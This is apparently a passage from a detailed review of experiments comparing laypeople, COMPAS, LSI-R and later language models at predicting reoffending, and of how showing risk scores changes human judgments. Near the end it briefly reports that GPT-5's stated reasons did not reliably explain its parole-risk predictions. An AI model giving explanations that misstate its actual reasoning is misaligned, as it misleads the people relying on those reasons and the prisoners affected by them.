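A later randomised experiment had a similar result. Duan, Ho and Yin (2022), in *The Influences of Task Design on Crowdsourced Judgement*, tested seven versions of the task, including one that only asked for a risk estimate and one that revealed the outcome after each answer. They used two sets of Broward defendants, with 949 participants for one set and 910 for the other. Nearly half the defendants in each set had reoffended. Accuracy did not differ significantly among the seven versions in either set. The experiment is a weaker test than you would expect from its size,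 because participants had less time to learn, seeing 32 or 20 vignettes instead of 50, and were less accurate in general, with a median below 60% in every version.

Lin and colleagues found considerably poorer human accuracy without feedback, but only where reoffending was less common. On the cases that Dressel and Farid used, people without feedback were still within three points of COMPAS. These results fit poorly with a common explanation of the 2018 study, that the workers did well because they received immediate feedback. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the workers' good performance "likely an artefact of study design" for this reason, and add that human accuracy was considerably poorer in studies without feedback.

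### When reoffending is rare

Feedback mattered far more when the outcome was rare. People often fail to allow for an outcome's rarity even when they know about it, an error known as base rate neglect. Logistic regression avoids this error because fitting the model makes its average prediction equal the average outcome in the training data. Lin and colleagues expected people to do badly when the base rate was far from 50%, unless they could learn that rate from experience.

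Participants read repeatedly on their screens that the base rate for violent rearrest was 11%, but without feedback they were right only 60% of the time. In every 1,000 predictions, about 400 were wrong. Only about 110 of the 1,000 involved defendants who were rearrested for a violent crime, so at least 290 of the errors were false alarms. People therefore predicted a violent arrest for about a third or more of the defendants who had none.

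With feedback, accuracy rose to 83%. That is about 170 errors per 1,000 predictions, so there were at most about 170 false alarms. By the time the graded answers began, a typical participant had seen 40 outcomes, only four or five of them violent arrests, and so had learned that such arrests were rare. Lin and colleagues report that people with feedback became less likely to predict reoffending as the task went on. Telling participants the rate had not had this effect.

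The answer format may explain some of the overestimation. Half of the scale lay above 50%, and people tend to spread their answers across the available options. An accurate forecaster of violent arrests would have used almost only the lowest two or three bands. A different scale might have produced fewer false alarms, but judges who sort defendants into low, medium and high risk face a similar temptation to use all three categories.

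COMPAS's accuracy of 89% is no better than that of predicting no violent arrest for anyone, as Lin and colleagues point out. COMPAS produces deciles, so the researchers must have converted them into probabilities, and almost all of those probabilities must have been below 50%. With scores converted this way, the tool was accurate because it hardly ever predicted violence. A court that treated every "high" score as a prediction of violence would be right much less often. The 29-point gap between COMPAS and people without feedback therefore mostly measures how much people overestimated the likelihood of a rare event, and is weak evidence of whether the tool can distinguish dangerous defendants from harmless ones.

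The AUC is a better test of the ability to identify riskier defendants, because it is not affected by a general tendency to overestimate risk. Yale Scientific's *An Algorithmic Jury* reports that the algorithm scored 67% on a measure that allows for the base rate, presumably an AUC of 0.67, and that people scored lower. COMPAS therefore had some of this ability, but 0.67 is ordinary for these tools.

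### Enriched vignettes

The third change was to the amount of information. Lin and colleagues expected a formula to outperform people when the facts were more numerous and complicated than those in the 2018 vignettes.

The Broward file has too few facts to test this, so the researchers used the LSI-R cases. The short vignettes gave a person's age, sex and number of past arrests. The enriched ones gave age and sex, then one sentence for each of the ten LSI-R domains, in random order. Each sentence described a low, medium or high level of risk, as in "He has never been convicted of a prior offense."

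The extra detail barely changed classification accuracy for participants or the fitted model, but it may still have been useful. Very few people in these datasets had an estimated risk above 50%, so the best yes-or-no prediction was "no" for nearly everyone, even with more information. Suppose new facts lower one person's estimated risk from 20% to 5% and raise another's from 20% to 40%. Both predictions would still be "no", but a probation officer could use the new estimates to decide whom to visit first.

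The difference between people and the model was clearer in how well they ranked cases. With the short vignettes, people ranked cases about as well as a model that used the same three facts. Enriching the vignettes improved the model's AUC but hardly changed people's.

Lin and colleagues also put the result in more practical terms, with the example of an agency that can supervise only half the people on its list and picks those with the highest predicted risk. The table shows what share of all reoffenders would be in that half when the vignettes are enriched and the people making predictions get no feedback. Picking at random would find 50%.

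| Reoffenders found in the riskiest half | People | LSI-R | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southwestern state (base rate 9%) | 58% | 74% | 80% |
| Midwestern state (base rate 29%) | 57% | 62% | 66% |

In the southwestern state, about 176 of the 1,954 people went back to prison or jail. Random selection would have found 88 of them, the participants' ranking about 102, the LSI-R 130 and the fitted model 141. The LSI-R and the model therefore had a substantial advantage over the participants, one that predicting "no" for everyone can't reproduce. The midwestern result is much less certain. Only about 90 people reoffended there, so the gap between the participants and the LSI-R is four or five people.

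The comparison is a little unfair to the participants in two respects. First, the model was fitted to the outcomes of all the other cases in the same dataset, so its weights reflected how much each factor mattered in that state, which participants without feedback had to guess. The LSI-R is a better comparison on this point because it simply adds up points and had not been fitted to these outcomes. Second, the LSI-R used its full scores, whereas the participants read sentences that reduced each domain to three levels and described the person's record in general terms instead of giving the exact number of past arrests. This loss of precision may have offset some of the benefit of having a broader range of information.

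These objections probably explain part of the gap, but they do not explain why ten additional kinds of relevant information did not improve people's rankings at all, while the model improved when given the same simplified levels.

### Overestimating risk and misjudging who is riskier

Lin and colleagues' results suggest two separate weaknesses in unaided prediction. People overestimate risk when reoffending is uncommon, and they make poor use of additional facts, so their risk rankings are weak.

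Suppose three invented defendants have true risks of 5%, 10% and 30%. One reader estimates 45%, 60% and 80%, which ranks them correctly but greatly overestimates each risk. This reader would wrongly predict that the second and third defendants will probably reoffend. Another reader estimates 15% for all three, which is right on average but doesn't help in deciding who needs supervision.

Outcome feedback should help the pessimistic reader quickly, because a long run of people with no new arrest shows that every estimate should be lower. Helping the other reader takes more data, because someone who judges 50 of the southwestern cases will see four or five people return to prison or jail, far too few to work out the importance of ten factors. Lin and colleagues did not compare rankings with and without feedback, since participants with feedback kept changing how they used the scale. They say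 that improving judges' rankings could be harder than correcting their tendency to overpredict.

To reduce the overestimation, they suggest that courts could ask judges to record their risk estimates and later send them the results, such as the reoffending rate of the people they had considered high risk. This would cost less than most reforms and would not require an algorithm. But it would work only for defendants whom judges released, so if judges detained nearly everyone they considered dangerous, there would be few outcomes to send.

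If an official's only error is to estimate risk too high, a risk score may seem to help a great deal, but regular feedback could provide the same help. A score has more to offer when it ranks people by risk more accurately, which in these experiments happened mainly when there were many relevant facts to combine.

### Equal numbers of black and white defendants

In *The Role of In-Group Bias and Balanced Data*, Biswas and colleagues (2020) gave each respondent a set of Broward defendants balanced by race and by whether the person reoffended. Half of the respondents were black and half were white, and none received feedback. Their predictions were less accurate than those in earlier surveys, but the false positive and false negative rates differed much less between black and white defendants. The researchers attribute the greater fairness to the balanced sets and the lack of feedback.

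That explanation is uncertain, because the survey differed from the earlier ones in both respects at once. Duan and colleagues later used the same 1,000 defendants and varied feedback at random. Without feedback, participants' false positive rate was 0.3 percentage points higher for black defendants than for white ones, and with feedback it was 2.6 points higher. The gaps in false negative rates were also small, at 2.3 and 4.6 points respectively, and the differences among the seven versions of the task were not significant. Feedback therefore does not seem to be the main cause.

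Lower accuracy may account for some of the improvement. A person who flips a coin for each defendant will have a false positive rate of about 50% for both groups, but the predictions will be useless. Adding guesswork to predictions also brings the two groups' rates closer together. Equal error rates are therefore more impressive when accuracy has not fallen.

Biswas and colleagues also found that both black and white respondents were more lenient towards defendants of their own race. The effect was small on average but much larger for a few defendants. Duan and colleagues went through the answers and found 17 defendants for whom the shares of black and white respondents predicting reoffending differed by at least 50 percentage points. Only ten people of each race had judged each defendant, so one would expect some gaps of that size by chance, but chance would not explain why respondents were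 more lenient towards their own race in all 17 cases.

### Which conditions resemble a courtroom

Lin and colleagues argue that their changed conditions are closer to actual practice, where judges seldom learn the outcome, base rates are often far from 50%, and officials have more than a handful of facts to consider. John Monahan, a University of Virginia psychologist who was not involved in the study but had worked with one of the team, said in Scientific American that he could not see how judges in those conditions could match statistical algorithms.

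Dressel and Farid replied that feedback only made up for the experience online workers lack. This assumes that officials learn the right lesson from experience, which they may not. Released defendants who are arrested again may well come back to the same courthouse, while those who stay out of trouble have no reason to. An official who learned from the people who return would overestimate how often defendants reoffend. Neither team tested this, because neither had judges among its participants.

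The two sides are also partly arguing about different questions. The 2018 conditions are reasonable for testing how well people can predict when they have good information and a chance to learn, but immediate feedback is unrealistic for testing how well officials predict now. No single base rate is the realistic one, because courts deal with both common and rare outcomes. The published Broward County file has a base rate near half for new arrests of any kind, even if errors in the file made that rate too high.

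Neither experiment closely reproduces the information available in a courtroom. Holsinger and colleagues complained that the 2018 vignettes picked out the relevant facts for people. That complaint also applies to the enriched vignettes, which list risk factors that the LSI-R's developers selected because they predict reoffending. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this and call for studies that include irrelevant and distracting material, as real case files do. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, citing later work by Goel and others, describe predictions from tidy vignettes as "boosted" human judgment.

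But a messier file need not make officials' predictions worse. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi divide what a judge sees into recorded facts that a tool also uses, useful facts that the tool lacks, and noise. A gang tattoo might be a useful fact, and a defendant's manner on a bad day might be noise. Vignettes remove both the useful extra facts and the noise, so the experiments measure only how well people combine recorded facts. Lin and colleagues have good evidence that people do this less well than a formula when there are many facts. An online experiment with written summaries cannot show whether judges gain more from the useful facts that the tool lacks than they lose to distraction.

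Dressel, who still considered the algorithms too inaccurate, told Yale Scientific that courts should rely less on prediction altogether. She cited New York's bail reform of January 2020, which, in the magazine's account, let people arrested for nonviolent crimes go home without bail regardless of their predicted risk. Lin agreed that the tools had shortcomings but thought that an imperfect algorithm could make inconsistent human decisions more consistent. They disagree mostly about how courts should treat people who might reoffend, and more accurate measurements of lay prediction would not resolve that.

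### Language models and the same vignettes

Lin and colleagues write in the notes published with their code that the LSI-R records behind two of the experiments are available only on request. The Broward file and the 2018 workers' answers are public, which may be why later researchers keep using them. Keri Mallari, who led the earlier experiments with photographs of defendants, later gave the same 1,000 vignettes to large language models.

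Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*, tested three 2024 language models, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Mistral NeMo. They gave each model the description and question that the 2018 workers had read and asked for a yes or no, without examples or feedback. None predicted better than the crowd of 20 or COMPAS. The best model nearly matched COMPAS, but only when the prompt stated the defendant's race. All three predicted reoffending more often than it occurred, which neither the crowd nor COMPAS did much on these cases. The overprediction was greatest for Hispanic defendants.

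The language models agreed with the crowd much more often than with COMPAS. They matched the crowd's majority vote for 83% to 87% of defendants and COMPAS for 60% to 67%, while the crowd and COMPAS agreed on 69%. Because the models and the crowd were similarly accurate and agreed this often, they must mostly have been wrong about the same people. Replacing the crowd with one of these models would save money, but adding a model to the crowd would contribute little new information.

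The researchers also tried adding a photograph, as Mallari's team had done with people. GPT-4o and Llama generally predicted reoffending less often and became more accurate, except for black defendants, for whom the results were mixed. A blank placeholder image had nearly the same effect as a face matched to the defendant's age, race and sex, so the effect came much more from the presence of an image than from what it showed. Lin and colleagues wanted future studies to test people for this kind of sensitivity to irrelevant material.

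A more recent experiment used far richer material and got a different result. *Computational Clinical Judgment* (Laqueur and Copus, 2026) asked seven language models to judge the risk of rearrest from the transcripts of 113 parole hearings, and compared them with a machine-learning model trained on 4,000 cases, each described by 91 facts from official records. GPT-5 predicted rearrest better than that model, even though it had not been trained on arrest outcomes for the task.

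With 113 hearings, the size of GPT-5's advantage is uncertain. GPT-5 is also a later and more capable system than those that read the Broward vignettes, so the richer material may not explain all of that advantage. Still, the result weakens the assumption that a formula necessarily does better when information is untidy. A transcript contains details that no list of variables records, and GPT-5 could apparently use them without a fitted formula. Laqueur and Copus also found that GPT-5's stated reasons did not reliably explain its predictions. A parole board that relied on those reasons could give a prisoner grounds for refusal that had little to do with the estimate.

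## Showing laypeople a risk score: the Green and Chen experiments

Because people make the final decisions, a score that predicts better than they do is useful only if seeing it improves their predictions. Ben Green and Yiling Chen tested this in three online experiments between 2018 and 2020. Participants who saw a score usually predicted better than those who did not. However, when the score was displayed in the ordinary way, they did worse than if they had given every defendant the same risk.

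### Five hundred defendants, with and without a score

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) first built their own risk score. They used the records of 47,141 people who were charged with felonies in large US counties between 1990 and 2009 and released before trial. Of these, 29.8% violated the terms of their release by missing a hearing, being arrested again, or both. The model used five inputs: age, type of offence, number of earlier arrests, number of earlier convictions, and whether the person had missed a hearing before. Its AUC was 0.67 on cases it had not been trained on, which is typical for a court tool. Green and Chen wanted a score that resembled those in use rather than the best possible one.

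Green and Chen recruited workers on Mechanical Turk and kept the 554 who passed attention and comprehension checks. Each participant read about 25 defendants from a set of 500 and estimated the chance of a violation in steps of ten percentage points. The vignettes gave the five facts the model used, plus race and sex, because judges would know these too. Of the participants, 304 were randomly chosen to see the model's estimate as well, and the other 250 did not see it. Everyone earned $2 plus a bonus of up to $2 based on the Brier reward.

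| | People without the score | People with the score | Score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Brier reward | 0.756 | 0.786 | 0.807 |
| False positive rate (cut-off at 50%) | 17.7% | 14.8% | 10.1% |

Showing people the score closed a little under 60% of the gap between the reward earned by unaided people and the reward for copying the score. Only 24% of those who saw the score earned more than they would have by copying it for the same 25 defendants, while 64% earned less.

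Of the 156 participants who explained how they had used the score, 79 started from it and adjusted it, 58 formed their own view first, 10 copied it and 9 ignored it. The average reward was 0.81 for those who copied the score, 0.77 for those who ignored it and 0.79 for everyone else. The groups that copied or ignored the score were tiny, but there is no sign that any other strategy beat copying.

### How far people moved towards the score

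To measure how much the score influenced predictions about a defendant, Green and Chen used three numbers: the average prediction of participants who saw the score (t), the average of those who did not (c), and the score itself (r).

influence = (t − c) / (r − c)

Suppose that people who don't see the score put a defendant's risk at 50% on average, the score is 30%, and people who see it give an average of 38%. The influence is (38 − 50) / (30 − 50) = 0.6, which means that the average moved 60% of the way from 50% to the score. An influence of 0 means that people ignored the score, and 1 means that they copied it. The ratio is unreliable when the score is close to the average prediction made without it, because the denominator is then close to zero. The researchers therefore left out 112 defendants for whom the two were within five points.

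The average influence was 0.61, which means that people gave the score more weight than their own judgment. The influence varied from answer to answer, and about 41% of answers matched the score exactly.

When the score was lower than the unaided estimate, its influence was almost the same for black defendants (0.61) and white defendants (0.60). When the score was higher, its influence was 0.68 for black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. Green and Chen call this a "disparate interaction", meaning a racial difference that comes from how people respond to a score and not from the score itself.

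The relative difference is 26%, but the absolute difference is small. When the score was higher, it was 11 points higher on average, and seeing it raised predictions by 7.5 points for black defendants and 6.3 points for white defendants. When the score was lower, it was 25 points lower on average, and seeing it lowered predictions by 14 points for both groups.

Participants' departures from the score also differed by race. They went above it in 30% of predictions about black defendants and 22% of those about white defendants, and below it in 29% of predictions about black defendants and 37% of those about white defendants. In a regression, race itself had no significant link to these departures. Participants tended to add risk for defendants who were young, faced a violent charge, had a longer record or had missed a hearing. The score already included these facts, so participants were counting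 them twice, and this affected black defendants more because they had longer records on average. If double counting is the cause, telling people what the score already includes might help, and Green and Chen tried something similar in their next experiment.

### Six ways of presenting the same score

Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, published later in 2019, compared several ways of presenting a score. In the pretrial arm, 1,156 participants each made 40 predictions about defendants from a new set of 300. Another 732 predicted whether loan applicants would fail to repay. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of six conditions.

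| Condition (researchers' label) | What participants did | Reward, defendants | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No score (Baseline) | Read the vignette and answered | 0.750 | 0 |
| Ordinary display (RA Prediction) | Saw the score with the vignette | 0.774 | 0.46 |
| Pre-filled answer (Default) | Found the score already selected as their answer, and could change it | Similar to ordinary display | |
| First estimate (Update) | Answered, then saw the score and answered again | 0.782 | 0.60 |
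| Explained score (Explanation) | Also saw which facts had raised or lowered the score | Similar to ordinary display | |
| Outcome revealed (Feedback) | Saw the score, answered, then learned the outcome | 0.751 | 0.01 |
| Score alone | | 0.803 | 1 |

The gain shows how far a condition closed the gap between unaided people and the score:

gain = (S_t − S_B) / (S_R − S_B),

where S_t is the average reward in the condition, S_B the reward without a score and S_R the reward of the score alone. For the first-estimate condition this is 0.032 / 0.053, or 0.60.

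Neither explaining the score nor filling it in beforehand made a significant difference compared with just displaying it. Asking for a first estimate helped, but only by 0.008 (p = 0.041). On its own, that would be weak evidence, given how many conditions the researchers compared. But the loan arm had a similar result, 0.813 against 0.802 (p = 0.019), which makes chance a less likely explanation.

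About two thirds of the improvement came before participants saw the score for the defendant they were judging. Their first estimates earned 0.772, compared with 0.750 for people who never saw a score, although both groups had the same facts about the defendant. Their final answers earned 0.782. Green and Chen conclude that seeing scores for earlier defendants had trained people. People with the ordinary display saw just as many scores, so it isn't clear why they benefited less. Perhaps making an estimate first helps people notice how far it is from the score, which is easy to overlook when they see the score from the start.

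*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) repeated the first-estimate condition with the same 300 defendants, and its results suggest that much of this training was imitation. Participants' first estimates came to resemble the scores but became only slightly more accurate. For example, people who always saw a score almost stopped answering 0%, which the model never gave, whereas people without a score gave that answer 10.5% of the time.

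Revealing the outcomes had the opposite effect. Among participants who were shown outcomes, 42.9% matched the score on the first defendant. After they had seen one outcome, the share averaged 26.4%, and answers of 0% became 1.8 times as common. Outcomes are always yes or no, and many participants seem to have started answering the same way, which lowers the average Brier reward. For defendants with a true risk of 30%, the average reward is 0.79 for answering 30% and 0.70 for answering 0%. With a true risk of 60%, answering 100% instead of 60% lowers it from 0.76 to 0.60. Revealing the outcomes cancelled the whole benefit of the score for defendants and about half of it for loans, where the gain fell from 0.68 to 0.33.

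This is compatible with Lin and colleagues' finding that feedback helped unaided people who had overestimated a rare outcome. Green and Chen's participants could learn the usual level of risk from the scores, so they had less to learn from outcomes. When people already have a reasonable estimate, feedback can draw them away from it. Lin and colleagues also found the improvement in yes-or-no accuracy, which does not change when someone answers 0% instead of 30%, and they left out the early answers, whereas Green and Chen averaged all 40.

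### The same answer for everyone

The gain formula starts from the reward of unaided people, which is a low bar. Unaided participants in the second experiment earned no more than they would have by answering 50% every time. A more demanding benchmark is a constant forecast close to the base rate. In that sample, 32.3% of the defendants violated their release terms. Answering "30%" for everyone earns 0.91 for each defendant who complied and 0.51 for each who did not, so the average is

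0.677 × 0.91 + 0.323 × 0.51 ≈ 0.781.

The same calculation for the other samples in the first two experiments gives the last column below.

| | Share with the bad outcome | People without the score | People with the ordinary display | Score alone | "30%" for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, defendants | 29.8% | 0.756 | 0.786 | 0.807 | 0.791 |
| Second experiment, defendants | 32.3% | 0.750 | 0.774 | 0.803 | 0.781 |
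| Second experiment, loans | 26.0% | 0.757 | 0.802 | 0.823 | 0.806 |

In all three samples, people who were simply shown the score did worse than the constant forecast. Those who made an estimate first did slightly better than the constant forecast, with 0.782 for defendants and 0.813 for loans.

The benchmark is a little unfair because it assumes knowledge of the base rate, which participants may not have had at the start. But a rough estimate would have been enough, since answering "40%" for every defendant in the second experiment scores 0.775, still slightly above the score of participants who saw the ordinary display. A court could also print the base rate at the top of a form, although giving participants the base rate did not stop those in Lin and colleagues' study from overestimating risk.

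In the second experiment, the score's predictions earned 0.053 more than those of unaided people. Someone who knew nothing about individual defendants could have gained 0.031 of that by giving the same sensible answer every time. The other 0.022 came from the score's ability to distinguish higher-risk from lower-risk defendants. The ordinary display improved people's rewards by 0.024, so the whole improvement could have come from making their answers less extreme. The rewards therefore do not show that people used the score to work out which defendants were riskier. The lower false positive rate in the first experiment does not show this either, because a forecaster who says 30% for everyone never flags anyone and has a false positive rate of zero.

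The participants may still have known something about risk, even if a constant forecast would have earned more. Suppose half of a group have a true risk of 25% and the other half 40%, and someone answers 10% for the first half and 80% for the second. This person has ranked the two halves perfectly but earns only about 0.70, while a constant forecast of 30% earns 0.78. A judge choosing whom to release would learn more from this person's answers than from the constant forecast. The benchmark does show that a large part of the measured benefit of a score may be available from something much simpler.

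### Judging the score and oneself

Courts often rely on officials to recognise when a score is wrong. Green and Chen point out that when the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed COMPAS at sentencing in *State v. Loomis* (2016), it told courts to "exercise discretion when assessing a COMPAS risk score" for each defendant. Their experiments tested whether participants could judge their own accuracy and that of the score.

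In the first experiment, participants who were more confident in their predictions did slightly worse (p = 0.02). Their ratings of the score's accuracy were not significantly related to how well it had done on their own 25 defendants, even though the score's average reward ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 between participants. In the second experiment, participants did not correctly judge their own accuracy or the score's, however the score was presented. When participants gave a first estimate, they rated the score as less accurate when it had done better.

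These tests were very hard to pass. Participants who weren't shown outcomes had nothing to check the score against. Those who were shown outcomes gave no better ratings, but everyone saw predictions from the same model, so differences in its accuracy between batches of 40 defendants were mostly due to chance.

The researchers also tested whether people relied more on the score for the defendants it predicted well. They did not in any of the five conditions, and in three they relied on it slightly less for those defendants. To do better, participants would have had to know which people with a score of 30% were going to violate their terms, and the facts in a vignette can't reveal that. The results still give reason to doubt that officials will catch the score's mistakes, since participants who overruled it showed no special insight into when to do so. But the results don't show that people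 would miss an obvious error, such as a score based on someone else's record.

Noti and Chen re-analysed the first-estimate condition. In 36% of predictions, the first estimate was strictly more accurate than the score, and in 32% of those cases the prediction got worse after the participant saw the score. The 36% figure is not evidence that people knew something the score had missed, because "more accurate" here means closer to what happened to one defendant, and a guess can be closer by luck. The model never gave a score of 0%, so someone who answered 0% for everybody would have been closer than the score for every defendant who complied, about 68% of the sample.

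### How well the racial gap holds up

The evidence for disparate interactions in the first experiment is borderline. The racial difference in influence, 0.68 against 0.54, is significant (p = 0.02), but the difference in how many points predictions rose, 7.5 against 6.3, is not (p = 0.076). Green and Chen also ran a test that treated every prediction as a separate observation, which gave p = 0.003. This overstates the evidence because each participant made 25 predictions and many participants judged the same defendant. When they grouped defendants by the gap between the score and the unaided estimate, the racial difference was significant only where the score was about ten points higher than the estimate.

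The second experiment makes chance a less convincing explanation. When the score was higher than the unaided estimate, it influenced predictions about black defendants more than predictions about white defendants in all five conditions with a score, and the difference was significant in three. The gap was especially large with the ordinary display, where the influence was 0.50 for black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants (p = 0.001). With that display, a score ten points above the unaided estimate would raise the prediction by five points for a black defendant and about one point for a white defendant.

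Asking for a first estimate reduced the gap to 0.07. Green and Chen describe this as a reduction of 81.5%, but in that condition they compared each answer with the same person's first estimate, while in the others they compared it with the average answer of a different group. The racial difference in departures from the score is a fairer comparison, because they calculated it the same way in every condition. It fell from 2.3 points with the ordinary display to 0.6, so asking for a first estimate probably did help.

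Noti and Chen, with 1,096 new participants, replicated the difference in influence in the first-estimate condition but not the difference in departures from the score. The failure to replicate the second difference is not very informative, because in the original experiment it was only 0.6 points in this condition and not quite significant (p = 0.053). They did not repeat the ordinary display, where both differences had been larger.

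Participants therefore probably responded more strongly to unfavorable scores for black defendants, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Showing the score also didn't necessarily make black defendants worse off. In the first experiment, it improved predictions about both groups by a similar amount, closing 58.7% of the gap in reward for black defendants and 59.7% for white defendants, and false positives became less common for both. People who saw the score still wrongly flagged black defendants about twice as often as white defendants (18.3% versus 9.0%). But much of that difference would exist without any disparate interaction, because the score itself had a higher false positive rate for black defendants.

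### From predictions to decisions

A judge has to predict a defendant's risk and also weigh it against the harm of detention, which takes away the person's freedom and perhaps their job. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested whether seeing a risk score changes how much weight people give to risk. Of their 2,140 participants, 1,040 considered defendants before trial and 1,100 considered applications for government home-improvement loans.

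In each setting, Green and Chen showed a risk score to half of the participants. A quarter of all participants made predictions, and the rest decided whether to release or detain a defendant, or whether to approve or reject a loan. Nobody did both, because asking people for a risk estimate would have made all of them think about risk. Green and Chen estimated how risky a defendant seemed to the people making decisions by averaging the predictions that other participants had made about the same defendant, using predictions made with the score for those who saw it and without the score for those who didn't.

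Seeing the risk score again improved people's predictions, from 0.72 to 0.75 for defendants and from 0.75 to 0.83 for loans. Giving the same forecast for every case would again have done better. In this sample, 36.0% of defendants violated their terms, so answering "40%" for everyone would have earned 0.768. Only 15.3% of borrowers defaulted, so answering "20%" for everyone would have earned 0.868.

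Disagreement among participants explains much of the shortfall for defendants. Predictions about the same person, made with the same information, had a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points. Variation of that size lowers the average score by 0.22², or about 0.05, which is roughly how far unaided people scored below the constant forecast. For loans, people also greatly overestimated the risk, predicting an average default rate of 38.5% without the risk score and 24.3% with it.

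Green and Chen modeled how the odds of detaining a defendant depended on perceived risk. Each extra ten points of perceived risk multiplied the odds by 1.82 when participants did not see the score and by 2.39 when they did. The table gives the model's estimates of how often participants would detain a defendant.

| Perceived risk | Detained, without the score | Detained, with the score |
|---|---|---|
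| 10% | 10.6% | 4.7% |
| 30% | 28.1% | 21.8% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 61.1% |
| 60% | 70.2% | 78.8% |

Participants who saw the score detained fewer people overall. The average chance of detention fell from 38.7% to 35.9% for white defendants and from 47.7% to 45.5% for black defendants. To separate the change in weighting from the change in predictions, Green and Chen simulated decisions about 4,375 other defendants. The change in weighting alone reduced detention by 4.9 points for white defendants and 3.0 points for black ones, so the racial gap widened by 1.9 points, from 5.6 to 7.5. (They report this as highly significant, but the test compares 1,000 simulated runs, and running more simulations would make almost any difference significant.)

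Green and Chen present the wider gap as a harm. But in the same simulation, fewer people in both groups went to jail, and false positives fell from 27.4% to 24.2%. Someone who cares most about the number of people in jail could reasonably see the change as an improvement. Green and Chen's concern about how the change came about is harder to dismiss, because nobody had decided that risk should count for more.

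In the loan experiment, people who saw the score predicted far fewer defaults but rejected about as many applications (23.1%) as people who did not see it (22.1%). Green and Chen conclude that the score made people more averse to risk. They estimate that, at a perceived risk of 30%, participants would reject 8.7% of applicants if they had not seen the score and 18.8% if they had. In their simulation, better predictions alone would have cut rejections from 22.2% to 14.9%, but the greater weight participants gave to risk brought them back up to 23.2%.

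There is a simpler explanation for at least part of this. People who have never seen a default rate may say 38% when they mean "fairly safe", then say 24% once they have seen typical rates in the scores, even if their opinion of the applicant hasn't changed. The people making decisions never had to choose a number, so they would reject the same applicants as before. In the model, though, they would seem to be rejecting people at much lower levels of risk.

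Green and Chen considered a related possibility, that the score affected decisions less than predictions. They rejected it because, among applicants whose perceived risk fell, almost half had a higher rejection rate when participants saw the score. But if the score had no effect on decisions, chance alone would raise about half of the rejection rates. The score did have some effect, since applicants whose perceived risk fell further also tended to do better in the decisions. It is still hard to say how much of the 8.3 points comes from a change in participants' attitude to risk and how much from a change in how they used percentages.

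The same problem may affect the results for defendants, though probably less, since average perceived risk hardly changed there. Unaided participants added about 28 points to their risk estimates for a previous missed hearing, while those who saw the score added about 20. If the estimates move closer together and the decisions stay the same, each ten points of perceived risk will appear to affect decisions more. The decisions did change somewhat, so this is unlikely to be the full explanation. A follow-up could ask the people making decisions to give a few risk estimates at the end, when the question can no longer influence their choices.

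### Laypeople with ten cents at stake

The participants were not judges, and they had little at stake. In the first experiment, a perfect prediction earned eight cents. Copying the score for all 25 defendants would have paid about ten cents more than participants earned without the score, and about four cents more than they earned with it. In the third experiment, participants who made decisions received no bonus, and no defendant went to jail because of their decisions. Some of the scatter in participants' answers may come from a lack of effort, and a judge deciding a real defendant's case might try harder.

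Green and Chen's main defence is that judges have many of the same weaknesses as other people. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list vignette experiments in which judges neglected base rates and let irrelevant numbers influence them. Green and Chen also cite court data from Kentucky and Broward County in which judges seemed to respond more harshly to scores for black defendants. This evidence makes it plausible that the same kinds of error occur in court, but it gives little indication of how large they are.

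Race could matter more to judges than it did as a word in a vignette, because they see a defendant's face and name. But judges may take less notice of the score. Green and Chen cite research in which experts were less willing to take advice, and a survey in which fewer than 10% of judges thought a statistical tool could predict risk better than they could. In their review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found frequent overrides and at most modest effects on real decisions, so an influence of 0.61 is probably too high for many courtrooms.

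Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, accept that such experiments are "no substitute for in situ evaluations" but recommend them for finding possible problems before a tool is used. This use is sensible because a court can check for a problem without assuming that it will occur. Professionals may even respond in the opposite way from laypeople. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that giving staff access to a risk tool reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. The sample included only 170 black children, and the experiment did not directly test disparate interactions in court, since deciding whether to investigate a family is a different task from predicting a missed hearing.

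## When the score is shown: anchoring, revision and selective advice

In Green and Chen's first experiment, people who saw a score gave it more weight than their own judgment. Other researchers used similar vignettes and found that scores hardly changed people's answers. The experiments differed in when the score appeared, what form it took and what question participants answered, which explains much of the disagreement about whether scores influence people.

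### Real scores and false ones

Vaccaro (2019), in *Algorithms in Human Decision-Making*, a Harvard undergraduate thesis, got both results with the same 40 Broward County defendants. In one experiment, 75 online workers saw only the defendants' profiles, 75 also saw each defendant's COMPAS score, and 75 saw the profiles, the scores and a warning, modelled on the one in *State v. Loomis*, that such scores might wrongly rate minority defendants as high risk. Participants were right 54.2% of the time without the score, 51.0% with it, and 53.5% with the score and the warning. These differences were not significant. COMPAS was right 65.0% of the time.

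In the other experiment, every participant saw a false score. One group saw the COMPAS score lowered by three points and the other saw it raised by three, within limits of 0 and 10. Participants' own risk scores then averaged 3.88 in the first group and 5.96 in the second. Vaccaro describes this as a 42.3% difference, which is the gap divided by the midpoint of the two averages; divided by the higher average, it is 35%. The two false scores for each defendant were three to six points apart, so the two-point gap between the groups' answers was between a third and two thirds of the gap between the scores they saw.

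The two results are compatible because accuracy can stay the same while many predictions change, as long as about as many become wrong as become right. In the first experiment, Vaccaro found that seeing the real scores shifted predictions in favour of white defendants relative to black ones, even though overall accuracy did not improve.

Vaccaro interprets the second result as anchoring, in which seeing a number before forming a judgment pulls the judgment towards it. In the classic demonstration from 1974, people watched a rigged wheel stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who saw 65 gave much higher estimates, even though the wheel had nothing to do with the question. A COMPAS score is different, because someone who believes it comes from working risk software has a reason to raise their estimate after seeing an 8.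 People in the experiment accepted scores that were wrong by up to three points, which is a problem if courts expect judges to catch errors. But they may have been anchored or may simply have trusted the tool. To find out which, researchers would have to vary whether people see the number before or after they make up their minds.

### Before or after a first answer

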